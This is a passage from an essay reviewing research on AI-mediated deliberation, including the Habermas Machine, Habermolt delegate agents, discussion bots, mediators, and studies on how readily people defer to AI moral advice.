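This could be harmless, since a polished statement may express someone's view better than a paragraph they wrote in five minutes. But people may also adopt a well-written statement that they couldn't defend, and the ratings don't show which is happening. Trouche and colleagues could tell which students had understood a puzzle by giving them new ones. Researchers could run a similar test here by asking people to justify the group statement or apply its reasons to a new case.

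The researchers also tested whether people converged just because they had seen other opinions. In a comparison experiment, 372 people in 75 groups read and rated each other's paragraphs instead of the AI's statements. Agreement in these groups didn't change. The paper's summary says these people "directly exchanged views", but they couldn't reply to each other. The result suggests that a joint draft brings people together more than reading separate opinions does. It doesn't show that AI mediation works better than a conversation, because no group in the study had one.

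In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won. They suggest that the procedure may bring people together whoever writes the statement. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials, reports that human mediators increased agreement about as much as the AI did.

One weakness of this evidence is that participants in those rounds had also read the AI's statement, even though they preferred the human one. If the finding holds up, the AI's main contribution is speed and scale. It writes a statement in seconds, whereas the human mediators needed several minutes, and it could in principle read thousands of opinions. A family of three doesn't need that speed or scale, so Helen, Paul and Nora might get much the same result from a tactful relative who takes notes.

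### What happens to the minority

An AI that aims for approval might write statements that please most of the group and ignore everyone else. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software to turn each opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, then measured where each fell on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal.

People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first drafts. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. Apparently the first drafts leaned towards the majority, the minority objected, and the AI gave the minority's opinions more weight in the revisions.

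The participants themselves tended to move towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were not significantly more likely to shift towards the majority, so the slant of the statements doesn't seem to explain this. Perhaps the majority had better arguments, or perhaps people in the minority realised they were outnumbered.

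The measure shows which side a text favours, but not whether it includes anyone's reasons. The AI could move a draft towards Nora by adding "some of us feel less obliged than others" without mentioning how her mother treated her. Nora might accept this wording because it acknowledges her position, but Helen and Paul would be no closer to understanding why she stays away.

### A citizens' assembly without the discussion

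Most participants came from an online platform for paid research, so Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people who resembled the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. These people met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and considered nine questions. The researchers called this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no experts or briefing, and its members exchanged views only through the AI.

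Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. On some questions, many groups also moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier to claim asylum rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

A biased AI could produce this pattern by nudging every group the same way. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of the statements a group saw and the direction in which its members moved. This is reassuring, although a test of this size could miss a small effect. They took the final ratings at the end of each session, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. Fishkin's participants in Dallas spent a whole weekend on their subject, and their opinions had still mostly drifted back within ten months.

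### What is left of the argument

Participants in these experiments still do some of the work of arguing. They have to put a reason into words and later find something wrong with a draft, which can take thought. But the Habermas Machine uses caucus mediation, in which each person deals only with the mediator, so participants never have to answer one another.

The explainer on LessWrong describes one group's session on compulsory voting. The AI wrote a statement that mostly opposed it and suggested that the government find ways to raise turnout without forcing anyone, an idea no participant had mentioned. By the end, four of the five participants opposed fining people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped contributing before the round of criticism.

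In a live discussion, someone would probably have noticed that the fifth person had gone quiet and asked why. A member of the group would also have proposed the compromise, and could have explained it and answered questions about it. Here the AI devised the compromise, which was the most inventive part of the work, and the participants only had to decide whether they liked it.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues leave open whether a group can write a good proposal without the trust that comes from talking, and whether its members will stick to it afterwards. A plan that everyone supports in principle, such as the siblings' rota, can still fail if they don't trust each other to carry it out.

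In surveys after the experiments, participants also reported gains beyond being able to write frankly in private. They mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt pushed towards a view, and often said they had learned about other people's opinions. These are their own impressions, and someone can feel well informed about the other side without being able to explain its case.

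The researchers see scale as the most important gain. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Most of these residents would otherwise have had no say, so the procedure wouldn't deprive them of an argument. But the researchers warn that AI statements written to win approval from so many people might be short and bland.

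They also worry about people who exaggerate. The system assumes that everyone reports their opinion honestly, but a participant who learns how it works might overstate their position to pull the draft their way. When people exaggerate in conversation, the others can challenge them, but in caucus mediation nobody else sees what a participant wrote.

### Habermas and the better argument

Habermas thought that people who make a serious claim take on a duty to justify it. When Helen tells Paul that he owes more than money, she implies that she could give good reasons for this to anyone who asked. If he challenges her, she has to give them or withdraw the claim. Ideally, only what Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument" should settle the matter. For this to happen, nobody affected can be shut out, everyone must be free to question anything, and nobody can threaten or deceive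 the others. No real discussion fully meets these conditions, but people can use them to judge how close a particular discussion comes.

He called this kind of talk communicative action. Its opposite is strategic action, in which a speaker just wants to get their way. If Paul gives in because Helen threatens to stop caring for their mother, they have an agreement, but her reasons didn't persuade him.

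Habermas also distinguished a consensus, which people accept for the same reasons, from a compromise, which each side accepts for its own reasons. Helen might accept "in time or in money" because the money would pay for a night carer, and Paul because it lets him stay abroad. The Habermas Machine would record two endorsements whether they had reached a consensus or a compromise. It could produce a fair compromise this way, but we can't tell from its ballots whether anyone found the other's argument better.

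Tessler and colleagues chose the name because, they wrote in 2024, Habermas proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, considers this a misreading. He says Habermas thought people must be open to agreement for an argument to make sense, but may well fail to reach it. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable".

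### The critics and the replies

Palomo Hernández mainly objects that the system treats people's preferences as raw material. Participants write twice and rank twice, always alone. The AI then looks for the text that best fits what they already want. He argues that people in a deliberation should work out together what they *ought* to want, by giving each other reasons. He and Alvaro Oleart call the result "deliberation without citizens" in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025). They attribute participants' changes of mind to the AI's calculation of what people will find acceptable.

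That last claim goes further than the evidence. The drafts contain other people's reasons, which a participant could find convincing. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes the objection more carefully, arguing that the experiments can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the AI found a wording that nobody minded. The results are "underdetermined" because they fit either explanation.

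Tessler has conceded part of this. At a public event in February 2025, an audience member asked whether the AI helps people reach agreement through reasoned argument or only refines the common ground they already have. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), he replied that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with more traditional discussion.

Some of Palomo Hernández's other objections are weaker. He says the system can't let a discussion end in disagreement, but Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement can list what the members agree and disagree on, and that people can endorse it as an accurate account of their dispute. The experiments did reward the AI for approval, though, which gives it little reason to sharpen a disagreement. He also criticises the designers for adding up people's preferences in a utilitarian way, but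 that describes an earlier version from 2022. The Habermas Machine counts rankings by the Schulze method. And he objects that an AI and its designers chose the questions, though he accepts that participants could choose their own.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the experiments measured the wrong things. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, he notes that they tracked endorsement and agreement but not whether participants came to respect, trust or understand each other. He thinks the friction that the system removes is the most valuable part of deliberation, because people's emotional reactions help others see what they value. If Helen's voice cracks when she mentions the nights, Paul learns something he might not learn from reading a paragraph. The surveys that Tessler and colleagues cite only partly address this objection, since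 they covered whether participants had learned about other views but not what they thought of the people who held them.

Sætra also worries that people may trust the AI because it seems neutral, as do the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg in a May 2025 letter to Science. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, participants may see the system as objective because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and how the designers tuned the model. Someone who knew that the designers had trained the model to win approval might read its statements more critically.

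If they are right, some of the agreement in the experiments is closer to deference than to persuasion. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same statement and telling one that an AI wrote it and the other that a person did. Opinions also converged around human mediators' statements, which counts somewhat against the idea that people agree only because they trust a machine.

Another answer to the critics is to have people use the AI before their discussion, not in place of it. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first worked through their own views with a chatbot that didn't push them in any direction. Their discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who hadn't reflected beforehand. Their advantage over people who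 had reflected on their own was slightly smaller. The benefit was largest in groups whose members disagreed. This approach keeps the private thinking that caucus mediation allows, and people still have to answer each other afterwards.

### Sending an AI to deliberate

A newer system leaves even less of the work to people. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that deliberates on their behalf. The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. It checks the open deliberations at intervals the user sets and joins those it judges it has enough information about. It then writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed group statements, and can propose its own. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method and recalculates whenever something changes.

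On Habermolt, the agents that serve as representatives read each other's opinions but don't discuss them either. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

The agents don't seem to represent their users very distinctly. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, with 1 meaning practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone scored 0.745 on average, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own software produced opinions that were just as alike, and agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive ones.

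Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions partly reflect the language models' own default views. If so, some of the agreement on Habermolt is between similar models and is weak evidence of what the users think. The comparison is rough, because it includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and the people who completed those interviews may already have had stronger or more unusual views.

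Users can correct their agents at any time, but they rarely do. Of 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Each week, the site emails each user about the action by their agent that is most likely to have misrepresented them.

The winning statements also tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found that the statements that best represented the agents' opinions were rarely specific enough to act on. A statement that names who must do what, and by when, gives somebody a reason to object. "Caring for our mother is a shared responsibility" would get three votes from the siblings' agents, but it doesn't settle who gets up at night.

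Better notes and longer interviews could make the agents more faithful. Low and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal that a good representative should lead the group to the same outcome as the person would have. But people's views can change during an argument, and an agent has only the views they held beforehand. Paul's agent would report that his money covers his share, because he believed that when it interviewed him. Helen's agent might mention the nights, and the winning statement might too. Paul would find out only if he went back to the site and read the statement, and Low and colleagues can't yet tell whether people who do that change their minds.

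## What happens when an AI takes part in a group's discussion?

An AI that joins a discussion can get people to mention more arguments, and one that prepares them beforehand can improve how they argue with each other. Live AI facilitators and mediators have had more mixed effects. Some helped groups pool information, while others mainly made the discussion more pleasant or less angry. People still address one another in all of these designs, unlike users of the Habermas Machine, so an AI could in principle strengthen group argument without replacing it.

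### A bot that supplies missing arguments

Groups can miss an argument because nobody thinks of it or nobody wants to raise it. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tried to supply such missing arguments with a program called ArgumentBot. They asked 66 experts for arguments about using AI in healthcare and compiled a list. Groups of four or five people in Britain then discussed the subject in a text chat for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with the list, picked a missing argument at random and posted it in a message that began "Have you considered".

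The researchers ran two trials, with 1,786 people in July 2024 and 2,611 that December, and published their hypotheses in advance. Some groups had no bot. In the others, a bot posted messages as "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)", and in December some of these groups saw a label saying that Alex was an AI.

In July, groups without the bot mentioned an average of 14.7 distinct arguments, and groups with it mentioned 16.2. In December, groups without the bot averaged 15.4, and groups with it averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on the label. These counts exclude the bot's own messages, but it posted up to three arguments per discussion, so the whole gain could come from people repeating or answering them. Vuk and colleagues think the bot may also have given people new ideas, but how often it did so can't be determined from the counts.

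Telling people that Alex was an AI made no significant difference. Its role seemed to matter more, since in December individual participants mentioned significantly more arguments only when Alex appeared as a moderator.

The trials counted arguments but didn't measure their quality, so an argument mentioned in passing counted as much as one the group examined for five minutes. In one chat, the bot pointed out that fitting AI into existing healthcare systems could be difficult, and the next person kept talking about efficiency without responding. Participants' shares of the comments also didn't become more equal. In December, people in groups with the bot felt they had less opportunity to contribute, and in most of those groups they also rated the discussion as less representative.

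A relevant argument can still come at a bad moment. Suppose Helen has just asked her brother Paul who should get up at three in the morning, and a bot asks whether the family has considered a stairlift. They may well need one, but the question lets Paul avoid answering Helen.

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes the opposite benefit, that fewer people go unanswered. People raised a broader range of topics when AI agents joined in, and they enjoyed the experience no less. Some agents mostly asked questions to draw people out, while others had personas and contributed their own views. A reply from an AI may keep someone talking, but it doesn't oblige the person she disagrees with to reply.

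### Facilitators that people liked

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three a task closer to a moral question, which was to help divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities whose causes ranged from women's rights to animal welfare. In each of three rounds, people privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text chat for five minutes, and privately divided it again. The researchers told them groups with more agreement would have more influence over where the money went.

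One experiment, with 68 groups, compared facilitators built on three AI models. Another, with 225 groups, compared two styles of AI facilitation against having no facilitator. One style relied on summaries, while the other used a list of common failures and had the AI step in when one occurred, such as a group agreeing without having given any reasons. The main measure was how much closer the members' allocations became during the discussion, on a scale from 0 to 100.

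Neither style increased agreement significantly, but there was little room for an increase because the typical group already scored about 91 after its first discussion. People still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the three members still contributed about as unequally as before, measured by number of messages, and groups wrote slightly fewer messages per round (14 compared with 15).

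The facilitator also sometimes wrote far more than the participants. In the comparison of models, the facilitator built on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. Newer models may be better at staying silent when they aren't needed, but participants liked this facilitator more than the one that wrote the least of the three tested.

The facilitator with the list of failures most often stepped in because people had not justified a proposal or were agreeing too early. According to the argumentative theory, these interventions should lead people to give better reasons. Yet participants used words such as "because" and "therefore" about as often with either style of facilitation. Counting these words is a crude test of the quality of argument, but the study had no better one.

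The AI did change some decisions. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with one style of facilitation than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the other. A city that checked only agreement and satisfaction would have missed this effect. After reading the chats, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating the splits people had proposed. If Paul says that Helen should do 80 per cent of the nights and a neutral summary lists his figure, the siblings may start bargaining from 80. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it covered nine charities, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

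### Finding the right candidate

A facilitator may help more when a group has to combine facts that are scattered among its members. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this with a hidden profile task, like the choice between Ana and Ben. In 138 groups of three, people chose between candidates for a university job. All three members knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also knew two that the others didn't.

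The AI facilitator could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members or play devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the facts about the candidates. In some groups it wrote to everybody, and in others to each member privately.

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups chose the best candidate. With either the public or the private facilitator, 26 of 46 did. At the start, only one member knew each of six facts about the best candidate. Groups with the public facilitator shared an average of 2.3 of these facts, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. The private facilitator had no significant effect on how many were shared.

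Part of the improvement may have come from helping groups agree, rather than from helping them find the best candidate. The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. With a facilitator, the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high, while the odds of a unanimous vote for the best candidate were 2.7 times as high. Some groups may therefore have succeeded because the AI helped two members who had already found the best candidate to persuade a hesitant third.

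Córdova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alsobay and others in which an AI facilitator led participants to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. They leave open whether their own facilitator would help with questions that have no correct answer. It might well get Helen, Paul and Nora to pool what they know about their mother's nights and the price of a carer, but whether living upstairs creates a duty is not a piece of information that one of them has and the others lack.

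### Preparing people to argue

The best evidence about the quality of argument comes from the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which people reflected with a chatbot before their discussion. Li, Revel and colleagues had participants read a neutral briefing on one of three American policies, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Then, for seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot, some wrote down their thoughts alone, and some watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the writing exercise covered the same questions: what people thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone might argue against them. The chatbot had instructions not to take sides or praise anybody's opinion. Participants then discussed the policy in groups of three for ten minutes.

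The main measure was the Discourse Quality Index, which scores messages on features such as how well participants justify their claims, how they treat counterarguments and whether they look for common ground. For example, a message scores low if the participant writes only "I'm against it", and high if they acknowledge the benefits of facial recognition, explain why scanning everyone goes too far and suggest allowing searches with a warrant.

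About 62 per cent of the groups that used the chatbot scored above the median video group, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the chatbot had no effect. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement over the video. The chatbot made no detectable difference in groups whose members all started on the same side, perhaps because they had little to argue about.

The same language model ran the chatbot and did the scoring, so it may have given higher scores to a style of argument that the chatbot had encouraged. This is less worrying because a second model gave the groups broadly similar scores, and when people scored 108 of the messages, their totals mostly matched the first model's. But their scores for respect for groups hardly matched the model's at all. No single feature improved significantly compared with the video groups, so it isn't clear which part of arguing the chatbot helped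 with most.

People who used the chatbot and people who watched the video did not differ significantly in how extreme or certain their opinions were, either before or after the discussion. Writing alone made people slightly more extreme at first, as the argumentative theory would predict, but this difference disappeared after they talked to others.

The chatbot mainly led people to reconsider earlier. During the preparation, 30 per cent of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote alone and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions. Before the discussion, chatbot users also reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than the video group did, but afterwards the difference was no longer significant.

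People's arguments can change even when their opinions don't. One participant began strongly opposed to police facial recognition and ended just as opposed. But after the chatbot raised the benefits for public safety, this person told the group that the technology could help find missing people, and discussed what protections it would need.

A chatbot like this might ask Paul how his mother's care works hour by hour. He might then realise that he doesn't know who gets up at night, and he would still have to talk to Helen about it. The experiment doesn't show whether using the chatbot would help him prepare better for the next argument without it.

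### Dissent in a machine's voice

Groups that agree too easily need somebody to object, but people who object only because they were assigned to often do it badly. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), they struggle to argue for views they don't hold, and constant opposition strains their relations with teammates. An AI has no friendships to protect, but Nemeth found that groups respond better to authentic dissent than to an appointed devil's advocate, so people might not take an AI's objections seriously.

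In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for an AI to dissent. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus, so the junior risked losing it by disagreeing with them. In 20-minute text chats, the groups chose a new team leader and a contractor. Role instructions led the seniors to favour the safe option and the junior to favour the bold one.

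Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted a counterargument to the majority every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about these messages, so they couldn't tell that some of the objections came from the junior.

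When the AI made its own counterarguments, juniors rated the decision-making process at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.8 without AI. With the private channel, their rating fell to 2.9. They also felt less safe to speak up, at 3.2 compared with 4.3, although the researchers had designed the channel to protect them. Overall, about 80 per cent of decisions still matched what the seniors wanted.

Interviews suggest why the private channel failed. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Some seniors also noticed that the AI changed its position to oppose whatever the group was agreeing on, as an appointed devil's advocate would. Ignoring the AI's own objections hurt nobody, but when an objection came from the junior, the junior saw it ignored and couldn't respond without giving up their anonymity.

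This suggests that someone in the room has to hold the dissenting view, and the others have to believe that someone does and that they owe this person an answer. Nora's siblings would have to respond if she told them her reason for staying away herself, but if the reason reached them as an AI's suggestion, they could treat it as one more consideration on a list.

The evidence for this is thin. Only 12 juniors tried each version, and their opinions came from a script, so their dissent wasn't fully authentic. Lee and colleagues measured how people felt and how much they typed, but not how good the arguments were. Their study had no groups with a second human dissenter, which would have shown how much more weight a person's support carries.

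Findings differ on how much it matters that a speaker is an AI. Labelling ArgumentBot as an AI made no difference. But in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt contributions from partners they took to be AI, although the gap narrowed when AI agents made up more of the group. People may be happy to mention a bot's argument but slower to change their own position because of it.

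People can also be too polite to an AI. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs who talked with an AI agent criticised it less than they wanted to, partly because the other person was watching. Most people were less critical when they consulted the agent alone, because its answers were personal and affirming. A partner may therefore make people more polite to an AI but also help them notice its mistakes.

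An AI can harm a group's discussion even when people don't know it is an AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied 905 people in groups of three, some of which secretly included one or two AI teammates. The groups discussed survival in the cold, a film plot, or whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or several pedestrians. Participants could seldom tell who was an AI. Contrarian AI teammates still made people feel less safe to speak and lowered the quality of the discussion, while supportive ones raised it.

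The objections may still have been useful. The raters gave higher scores to groups that shared ideas, engaged with each other and moved towards a synthesis, and a persistent objector makes synthesis harder. They also scored whole chats without knowing who was an AI, so a supportive AI could raise its group's score with its own messages.

### Calmer disputes and better bargains

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested whether an AI could help two people who were already quarrelling to settle. In 164 text disputes, a participant played an online seller whose customer said he had received the wrong basketball jersey. The seller thought the customer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to agree on the refund, the two reviews and any apologies, or walk away.

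An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, an untrained human mediator joined 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The parties still wrote to each other, and the mediator could add a message after any of theirs. But an AI played the customer in every dispute, so the study doesn't show how two angry people would respond to mediation.

Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator stepped in. It did not fall significantly with a human mediator or with none. Another language model rated the emotion, and its ratings matched human judgments moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness. Sellers or customers walked away from 47 per cent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58 per cent with a human one and 54 per cent with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

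The AI mediator also suggested trades at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. To measure how good a deal was, Hale and Gratch had each side divide 100 points among the issues according to how much it cared about them. The customer always gave 57 points to the refund and 16 to removing the seller's review. Suppose a seller gives 50 points to removing the customer's review and 20 to avoiding a refund. If they agree on a full refund and remove both reviews, the customer scores 73 and the seller 50, for a total of 123. If the seller had instead given 20 points to removing the review and 50 to avoiding a refund, the same deal would total 93.

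Trades are worth most when the two sides care about different things. In such disputes, deals tended to be worth more with an AI mediator than with a human one, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The study's human mediators were untrained, and professionals might have done better.

These scores don't depend on who was right. The best bargain would be the same whether the customer misread the listing or the seller sent the wrong jersey and then lied in a review. Ending the quarrel this way is often sensible when the sum is small and the two will never meet again, but it may not be enough for a family. An AI could suggest that Paul pay for a night carer in return for Helen no longer mentioning his absence, and both might be better off. But they would not have settled what he owes, and the question could return as soon as the money ran out.

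Calmer messages could also be a sign of either better or worse moral reasoning. People who are less angry may listen better and so understand an objection more easily, but they may also have stopped pressing a complaint that deserved an answer. Hale and Gratch measured emotions and bargains, so their results don't show which happened.

### Which interventions add arguments?

The studies can be grouped by what the AI did to the arguments. Their results can't be ranked on one scale because the studies used different tasks and measures.

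| What the AI did | Effect on the arguments | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Posted missing arguments | Added one or two per group | Number of arguments |
| Facilitated a choice between charities | No clear effect | Agreement, preference |
| Facilitated a hiring decision | Brought out more facts when it addressed everyone | Unanimous correct choices |
| Prepared people beforehand | Improved the arguments people made themselves | Quality of discussion |
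| Objected to the seniors' view | Added objections that seniors sometimes ignored | Safety, satisfaction |
| Reworded a junior's objections | Passed them on but hid who held them | Safety, satisfaction |
| Mediated a sales dispute | Turned competing claims into trades | Emotion, value of the deal |

Only the preparation study directly measured how well people argued with each other and found an improvement. Its chatbot raised a consideration from the other side, as an opponent would, but left the group to answer it. For the siblings, an AI that prepared each of them separately and then stayed out of their conversation would fit this evidence better than one that sat in on it. The findings may not apply to them, though, because the experiments involved strangers who typed to each other for five to twenty minutes, while Helen, Paul and Nora have been having versions of this argument since they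 were children.

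## What happens when people ask an AI who is right?

People often move towards a moral view that an AI gives them, and in one experiment a recommendation without reasons moved them as much as one with good reasons. In most private quarrels, the AI also gets only one side's account. Both support the worry about AI adjudicators, but most of the evidence comes from short experiments on invented dilemmas. When people had to decide what to do with a real cash prize, AI advice made no detectable difference to their choices.

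### How often people ask

Cheng and colleagues went through real conversations to count how often people ask an AI for a judgment and how often they ask for help in reaching their own. They used about 68,000 prompts from two public collections and 140,000 that 52 people donated from their own chat histories. Their categories cover four tasks. In each, a person can hand over the work or keep it, as these questions from Helen might show:

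| Task | Handing it over | Keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | "Is Paul angry with me?" | "What might Paul's message mean?" |
| Judging | "Was Paul wrong to miss the hospital meeting?" | "What should I consider before I blame Paul?" |
| Deciding | "Should I stop doing the nights?" | "What could we do about the nights?" |
| Writing | "Write to Paul about the nights." | "Make my message to Paul less angry." |

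Strictly speaking, only the question about the hospital meeting asks for a verdict, but someone who asks whether Paul is angry may also get a verdict on Paul.

Most messages to chatbots concern other things, such as code or facts, and only about 22 per cent of the donated messages fitted any of these categories. But when people asked what something meant or whether it was right, they left the judgment to the chatbot in more than 90 per cent of requests in both public collections. Requests about what to do or write were more evenly split.

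The donors also became more likely to hand over the work to AI when they asked personal questions, with the odds that they did so in a given message rising by about 40 per cent a year. In conversations about relationships, the odds that they asked for a judgment in a given message doubled each year between September 2024 and August 2026. Requests that handed over the work stayed at about the same share of everything the donors typed, partly because the donors asked AI to write fewer messages for them. The number of these requests still more than doubled each year because the donors used AI much more.

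The donors all used AI regularly for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for the general public. An AI sorted the messages, and human coders agreed with it nine times out of ten when it identified a request for a judgment, but less than half the time when it identified a request to interpret someone's behaviour. The figures for moral judgments are therefore more reliable than those for questions like whether Paul is angry.

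Many donors had not realised how they used AI. They ranked asking for information to help them make a judgment as their second most common use, but it was one of the rarest. After seeing the analysis, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they wanted to, while 25 thought they used it about the right amount. Nineteen planned to hand over fewer judgments and decisions. One donor "felt a little gross". When Cheng and colleagues asked why they took personal questions to an AI, 81 per cent said it was there when they needed it, and 58 per cent said it felt less judgmental than a person.

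### Who trusts a chatbot with a moral question?

In the more recent public collection, people aged 34 or under handed a larger share of their personal questions to AI than older people did. Men also handed over a larger share than women, and weekly users a larger share than occasional users.

People may also ask an AI for answers that they wouldn't ask a person for. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 520 Americans discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to leave a job. All of them talked to an AI, but the researchers told about half that their partner was human. Roughly a quarter of that half found this hard to believe. Participants left the judgment or decision to their partner in 20 per cent of their messages when they knew it was an AI, compared with 11 per cent when they were told it was human. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the AI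 also wrote differently when it was presented as human.

In surveys, people say they would rather have moral advice from a human. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave 642 people dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Before seeing any advice, people preferred a human expert to ChatGPT 72.6 per cent of the time. Others read the columnist's answer next to one by GPT-4, a model from 2023. They chose the columnist's answer 53.2 per cent of the time when they knew who had written each one, and 46.3 per cent of the time when they didn't.

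Meincke and colleagues conclude that people's aversion to AI advice shrinks once they see how good it is. Part of the drop may come from asking the groups different questions. The first group said whom they would want advice from, while the others said which advice was more useful. A person can find a chatbot's answer useful and still want to talk to a priest. Newer models would probably do at least as well as GPT-4.

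Distrust may also depend on what people expect an AI to say. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people expect an AI to give more utilitarian advice than a human would, and they trust it less when it does. Helen might be suspicious of a chatbot that told her to put her mother in a home because the move would make four people happier on balance.

### Following advice from a source one doesn't trust

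People who say they distrust an AI's moral advice may follow it anyway. Krügel and others found in 2023 that people changed their judgments about sacrificing one person to save several after reading ChatGPT's advice, and that they underestimated how much it had influenced them. Few people face such a choice, so later researchers studied more ordinary dilemmas.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies. In the first, 189 people in Britain read advice on six dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who will pay $300. An AI wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought a philosopher had written it. Some read advice to act selfishly and others read advice to act unselfishly. On a 100-point scale, these two groups' judgments ended up about 13 points apart,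 each in the direction of the advice. People rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but his advice was no more persuasive.

In the second study, 490 people first tried an AI adviser that the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. For someone whose colleagues weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and keeping at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated it very poorly. Yet when it later gave them sensible advice about a moral dilemma, they changed their answers as much as people who had used the helpful version.

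These two results suggest that people respond to the advice and not to its source, as defenders of AI advice would hope. But in the third study, recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than recommendations with none. Only absurd reasons seemed to put people off. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer by whether it seems good enough, which the researchers regard as a form of deference.

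More charitably, the bare recommendation may work as a hint. A person who hears "sell it to your uncle" can easily work out why, because everyone knows the reasons for keeping a promise. Giving people a new case to judge would help show whether they worked out the reasons or deferred to the AI.

The laptop experiment is troubling when compared with results on logic puzzles. In the study by Trouche and colleagues, nobody who had solved the bat-and-ball problem gave up the right answer after reading an argument for the wrong one. But in moral dilemmas, people shifted toward whichever option they were advised to choose, and in the second study selfish advice shifted them further than unselfish advice. Unless the two options are equally good, some of these people moved away from the better one. An AI that gave consistently good advice might therefore improve people's judgments, but their own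 scrutiny would do little to protect them from bad advice.

### An AI compared with a crowd

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Asch's experiment on group pressure to moral questions. In the study, 165 people in Russia answered 18 dilemmas, many about sacrificing one life to save others. Some were on a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. Others heard recordings in a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. The recordings gave either an answer alone or an answer with a sentence or two of reasoning. For 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers had the actors and the supposed AI give answers that most people would reject.

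The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, while the AI that gave answers without reasons influenced them less. One person who had heard only such answers called the AI "simply a soulless machine".

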